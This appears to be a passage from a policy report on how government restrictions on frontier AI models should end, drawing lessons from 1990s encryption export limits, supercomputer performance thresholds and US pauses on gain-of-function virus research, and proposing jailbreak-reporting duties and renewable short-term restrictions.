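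A reporting duty still has advantages over a telephone call from an investor. The same definition applies to every developer, so a company whose model meets it has to report even if nobody with access to the White House has tested that model. Officials can check a written report, and if there is a deadline, they know when it is due. In June, Anthropic had only verbal evidence of the government's concern when it had to decide whether to shut down its newest product.

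Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring reports of serious jailbreaks before anyone exploits them, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. They would need to define "serious", perhaps by using a corrected version of the severity scale. Developers could have 72 hours to report any jailbreak that might be at level 3 or above, including those sent in by outside researchers, and CAISI could then test the technique on harder problems. Researchers would also need to be able to report directly, because a developer might score every jailbreak low to avoid reporting it. If the test confirmed the danger, the government could show a court its reason for suspending the model.

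## When and how a restriction ends

A government that suspends a model or delays its release also has to decide what will end the restriction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic set no end date, and the controls on Fable 5 ended when he accepted the company's commitments. Besides an official's decision, a restriction can end on a fixed date, when someone meets a condition, or when similar models become so widely available that the threshold for restriction rises past the restricted model. These options differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof and whether the restriction continues if no one acts.

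| What ends the restriction | Who bears the burden of proof | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The authority, if it wants an extension | The restriction ends |
| A condition, such as a passed safeguard test | Usually the developer | The restriction continues |
| A threshold that rises with what is freely available | Whoever has to show that comparable models exist | It ends if the threshold follows a formula, and continues if officials have to change it |
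| A decision by the authority | In practice the developer, which has to persuade officials | The restriction continues |

A fixed end date suits a restriction that allows time for a review. If the NSA hasn't finished testing a model after the 30 days in the June 2026 order, nothing in the order stops the developer from going ahead. But someone has to choose the date before anyone knows how long the testing will take.

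The conditions for ending a restriction can depend on the developer's own work or on other people's. A developer can improve its safeguards until they pass a test, but it can't make a hospital install a patch. If a restriction lasts until "defences are ready", the developer may wait indefinitely for other organisations to act, so it seems fairer to make the authority show that those organisations still need more time. Someone also has to check whether either kind of condition has been met, and a restriction can last longer than necessary because the testers are busy.

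A rising threshold, like the floor in the 2025 rule on weights, ends a restriction once the restriction no longer prevents anyone from getting similar capabilities, whether or not the model is safe. If officials decide when to end a restriction, they can consider secret evidence and sudden changes, but this approach gives the developer the least guidance on what to do or how long to wait.

### Encryption and the length of a key

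In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence and police. The limits depended on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer testing a billion keys a second would get through all 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible 40-bit keys in 18 minutes, but would need more than two years to test every 56-bit key.

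*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualify for a seven-day review. Companies could export 56-bit products more freely only if they promised to build or market "key recovery" products, which let legally authorized officials read messages without the user's knowledge. They had to renew this permission every six months by meeting milestones in an approved plan. The arrangement was due to end on 31 December 1998.

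Only the permission expired on that date, so if nobody acted, companies would again need licences to sell 56-bit products to new customers. An expiry date therefore helps a restricted company only if it applies to the restriction itself.

President Clinton also prevented foreign competition from ending the controls on encryption. Export law had procedures for considering whether comparable goods were available abroad, but he exempted encryption from them. He said in his order that exports might do harm even where foreign products were just as good, and that a court couldn't examine the facts about foreign availability without exposing secrets.

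The limits soon looked dated. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. That September the administration announced looser rules for several industries, including insurance and healthcare, and a year later it dropped most of the remaining limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell products with any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. It also let programmers post freely usable source code online if they sent the agency a copy or the web address.

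The new rule also changed the default, so that a company could ship to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a complete request unless the agency told it otherwise. The agency could stop the 30-day count if the company withheld information. De Mooy's proposal for AI reviews, described earlier, has a similar default. The final version of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, published in October 2000, dropped the 30-day wait for the European Union and eight other countries.

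Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the controls in court because he wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, without a licence. He won in the district court, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still treats that court's 1997 ruling as the leading case on encryption and free speech. An appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication because they burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

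The panel's ruling is not a binding precedent, because the court's chief judge withdrew it on 30 September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). The administration had announced its new policy two weeks earlier. Fear of losing in court and fear of losing sales abroad were both reasons for the change, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

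The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a customer who couldn't buy an American product because of the export limits on key length could get equally good protection from a foreign one. Someone denied a frontier AI model has to use one that is several months behind. Restricting a model can therefore keep a capability from people, which the key limits couldn't do, but only until other developers catch up.

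The comparison with encryption fails when it comes to harm. Encryption mainly protects its user, so weak keys left ordinary people abroad more exposed to thieves. A model that writes exploits can protect its user or help attack others, and ending a restriction on it puts more people at risk. Bernstein also had an advantage that a developer might lack, because programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

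### Computers that outgrew their thresholds

Export controls on powerful computers applied above a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold rose with the market, but officials had to raise it themselves. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the levels above which an exporter needed a licence.

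| Date | Licence threshold, in MTOPS | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for others | China, Russia, India and similar destinations |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for others | The same group |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | The same group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
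| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | The same group |

The licensing threshold for computers rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), at least 30 times the 1992 threshold. Without the increases, officials would have had to license ordinary office computers.

Congress slowed the process after American computers turned up at military research sites in Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Exporters had to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of most concern, and could go ahead if none of four departments objected within ten days. The president could raise the notification level, but only six months after justifying the change to Congress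 in writing. At one doubling in speed a year, computers became about 40 per cent faster during that wait.

By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to end the controls on computer exports because he thought no meaningful standard for them remained, but the law required him to keep them. A year later, officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

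The last increase in the table may have come too early. When the Bush administration raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, it told Congress that computers of that power would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that only one of the ten was making such a machine in May 2002. Officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not studied foreign suppliers. The administration's report to Congress also left out that some countries of concern had had difficulty building computers in this range themselves.

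A regulator could avoid this mistake with AI models by raising a threshold only after testing a comparable model, not when a company predicts one. Testing an open-weight model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, is much easier than checking ten manufacturers' production plans. But the test has to cover the ability that prompted the restriction.

Officials also disagreed about whether several weaker computers could replace a strong one. The State Department thought controls no longer worked because buyers could link ordinary machines together, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that such a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful computer. AI regulators face a similar question when an attacker can run a weaker open model thousands of times. They would need to test the open model with a generous computing budget before deciding that it was not comparable to the restricted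 one.

Raising the threshold was less risky for computers than it would be for models. A fast computer isn't enough to simulate nuclear explosions accurately, because the simulation also needs data from real tests, which few countries have. A model can itself supply some of the expertise a country lacks. The United States could also get a computer back, as it did in 1997 with a machine that Sun Microsystems' distributor had sold to a Chinese military institute. If a model's weights had been published, lowering the threshold again would not bring them back.

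### The pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that researchers could reasonably expect to make the viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. Such experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Scientists do them to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but an accident could also cause one.

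The pause in funding for gain-of-function research was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials planned six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, but the process took 38 months. On 19 December 2017 the health department issued a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, and NIH ended the pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

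The researchers couldn't end the pause by making their laboratories safer, because it depended on officials finishing a policy. They could only ask for an exception on the grounds of urgent public health or national security. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the pause affected 21 projects already under way and that 10 later received exceptions. The exceptions reduced the burden of the delay, but they also let some work continue before the new review existed.

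*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four projects that have gone through that review, two of which the pause had interrupted. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, denied that the new policy was a big change. Still, replacing the pause with a review gave researchers a way to get a decision on a particular experiment.

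A second suspension began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the White House science office had 120 days, until 2 September, to revise or replace the existing policy. Reason (2025) reported that month that the office had missed the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

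Even then the suspension continued. Agencies have another 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension stays in force until they issue it and the new review bodies exist. Giving officials a deadline therefore does not make a restriction expire on that date. The science office faced no penalty for missing its deadline, and researchers had to keep waiting.

The new policy permanently bans federal funding for the most dangerous work. Researchers whose experiments might fall into that category must assess the risks and have an independent body review the proposal before they can receive federal money. The body aims to answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable". If it takes longer, researchers do not get the kind of default approval that encryption exporters gained in 2000.

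A funding pause could work because the government was paying for the experiments and knew which laboratories were doing them, but AI developers mostly use private money, and many are abroad. After three years, the pause was still preventing some experiments in those laboratories, whereas a three-year ban on one company's model would prevent very little once others had caught up. The 2026 policy largely exempts research done only on computers, so it offers little guidance on controlling a biological AI model.

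### Four months of lead and a six-month restriction

A restriction on a model can last longer than it is useful or end before defenders are ready. If a comparable open-weight model will appear four months after a developer finishes its own, a 30-day review starting on the first day uses a quarter of that lead. A six-month restriction continues for two months after the other model appears. During those two months, attackers can use the open-weight model, and the restriction deprives only the developer's customers.

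| Restriction | Catch-up time | Months before a comparable model appears | Months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 4 months | 1 | 0 |
| Six months | 4 months | 4 | 2 |
| Six months, starting two months late | 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| Six months, with rivals also bound | 8 months | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, a law or an agreement makes rivals wait too, which doubles the catch-up time. The eight-month figure is invented, but the catch-up time always depends on the fastest developer that the rule doesn't cover. Restricting three rivals doesn't lengthen it if a fourth, unrestricted rival would have caught up first anyway.

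Suppose defenders need five months with the restricted model to find and repair the most serious flaws. If they get access after the 30-day review, they will finish in month six, two months after attackers have a comparable model. Extending the restriction from four months to six wouldn't help them, because attackers would no longer need the restricted model. Giving trusted defenders access on the first day of the review would cut the dangerous period from two months to one. Early access is risky if nobody has yet checked how the model behaves, so it would have to start with a few users in isolated systems.

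The right length is also uncertain. If the catch-up time were eight months instead of four, the same six-month restriction would end two months too early rather than two months too late. A single fixed date is therefore a poor choice for any restriction that lasts longer than a review. An authority could set a short term, perhaps 60 days, and renew it only with published reasons, such as how many critical systems still need repairs. The restriction would end early if the safeguards passed a test or if testers confirmed that a comparable model was freely available.

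If the authority misses the renewal date, a restriction on hosting a model should normally end, because the provider can still withdraw the model. The case for continuing a restriction is stronger when the developer wants to release the weights of a model more dangerous than any open one. But unless that restriction ends automatically once a comparable open model exists, officials could keep it in place for years by failing to review it.

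An expiry date also may not end a restriction if other laws let officials keep or restore it. The main US export statute expired on 20 August 1994, but the president kept the export regulations in force under emergency economic powers, and presidents relied on those powers for most of the next 24 years. The Commerce Department likewise kept the right to restore its controls on Fable 5. A law that limits a restriction to 60 days would therefore also have to bar officials from reimposing it under another power on day 61, unless they had new evidence.
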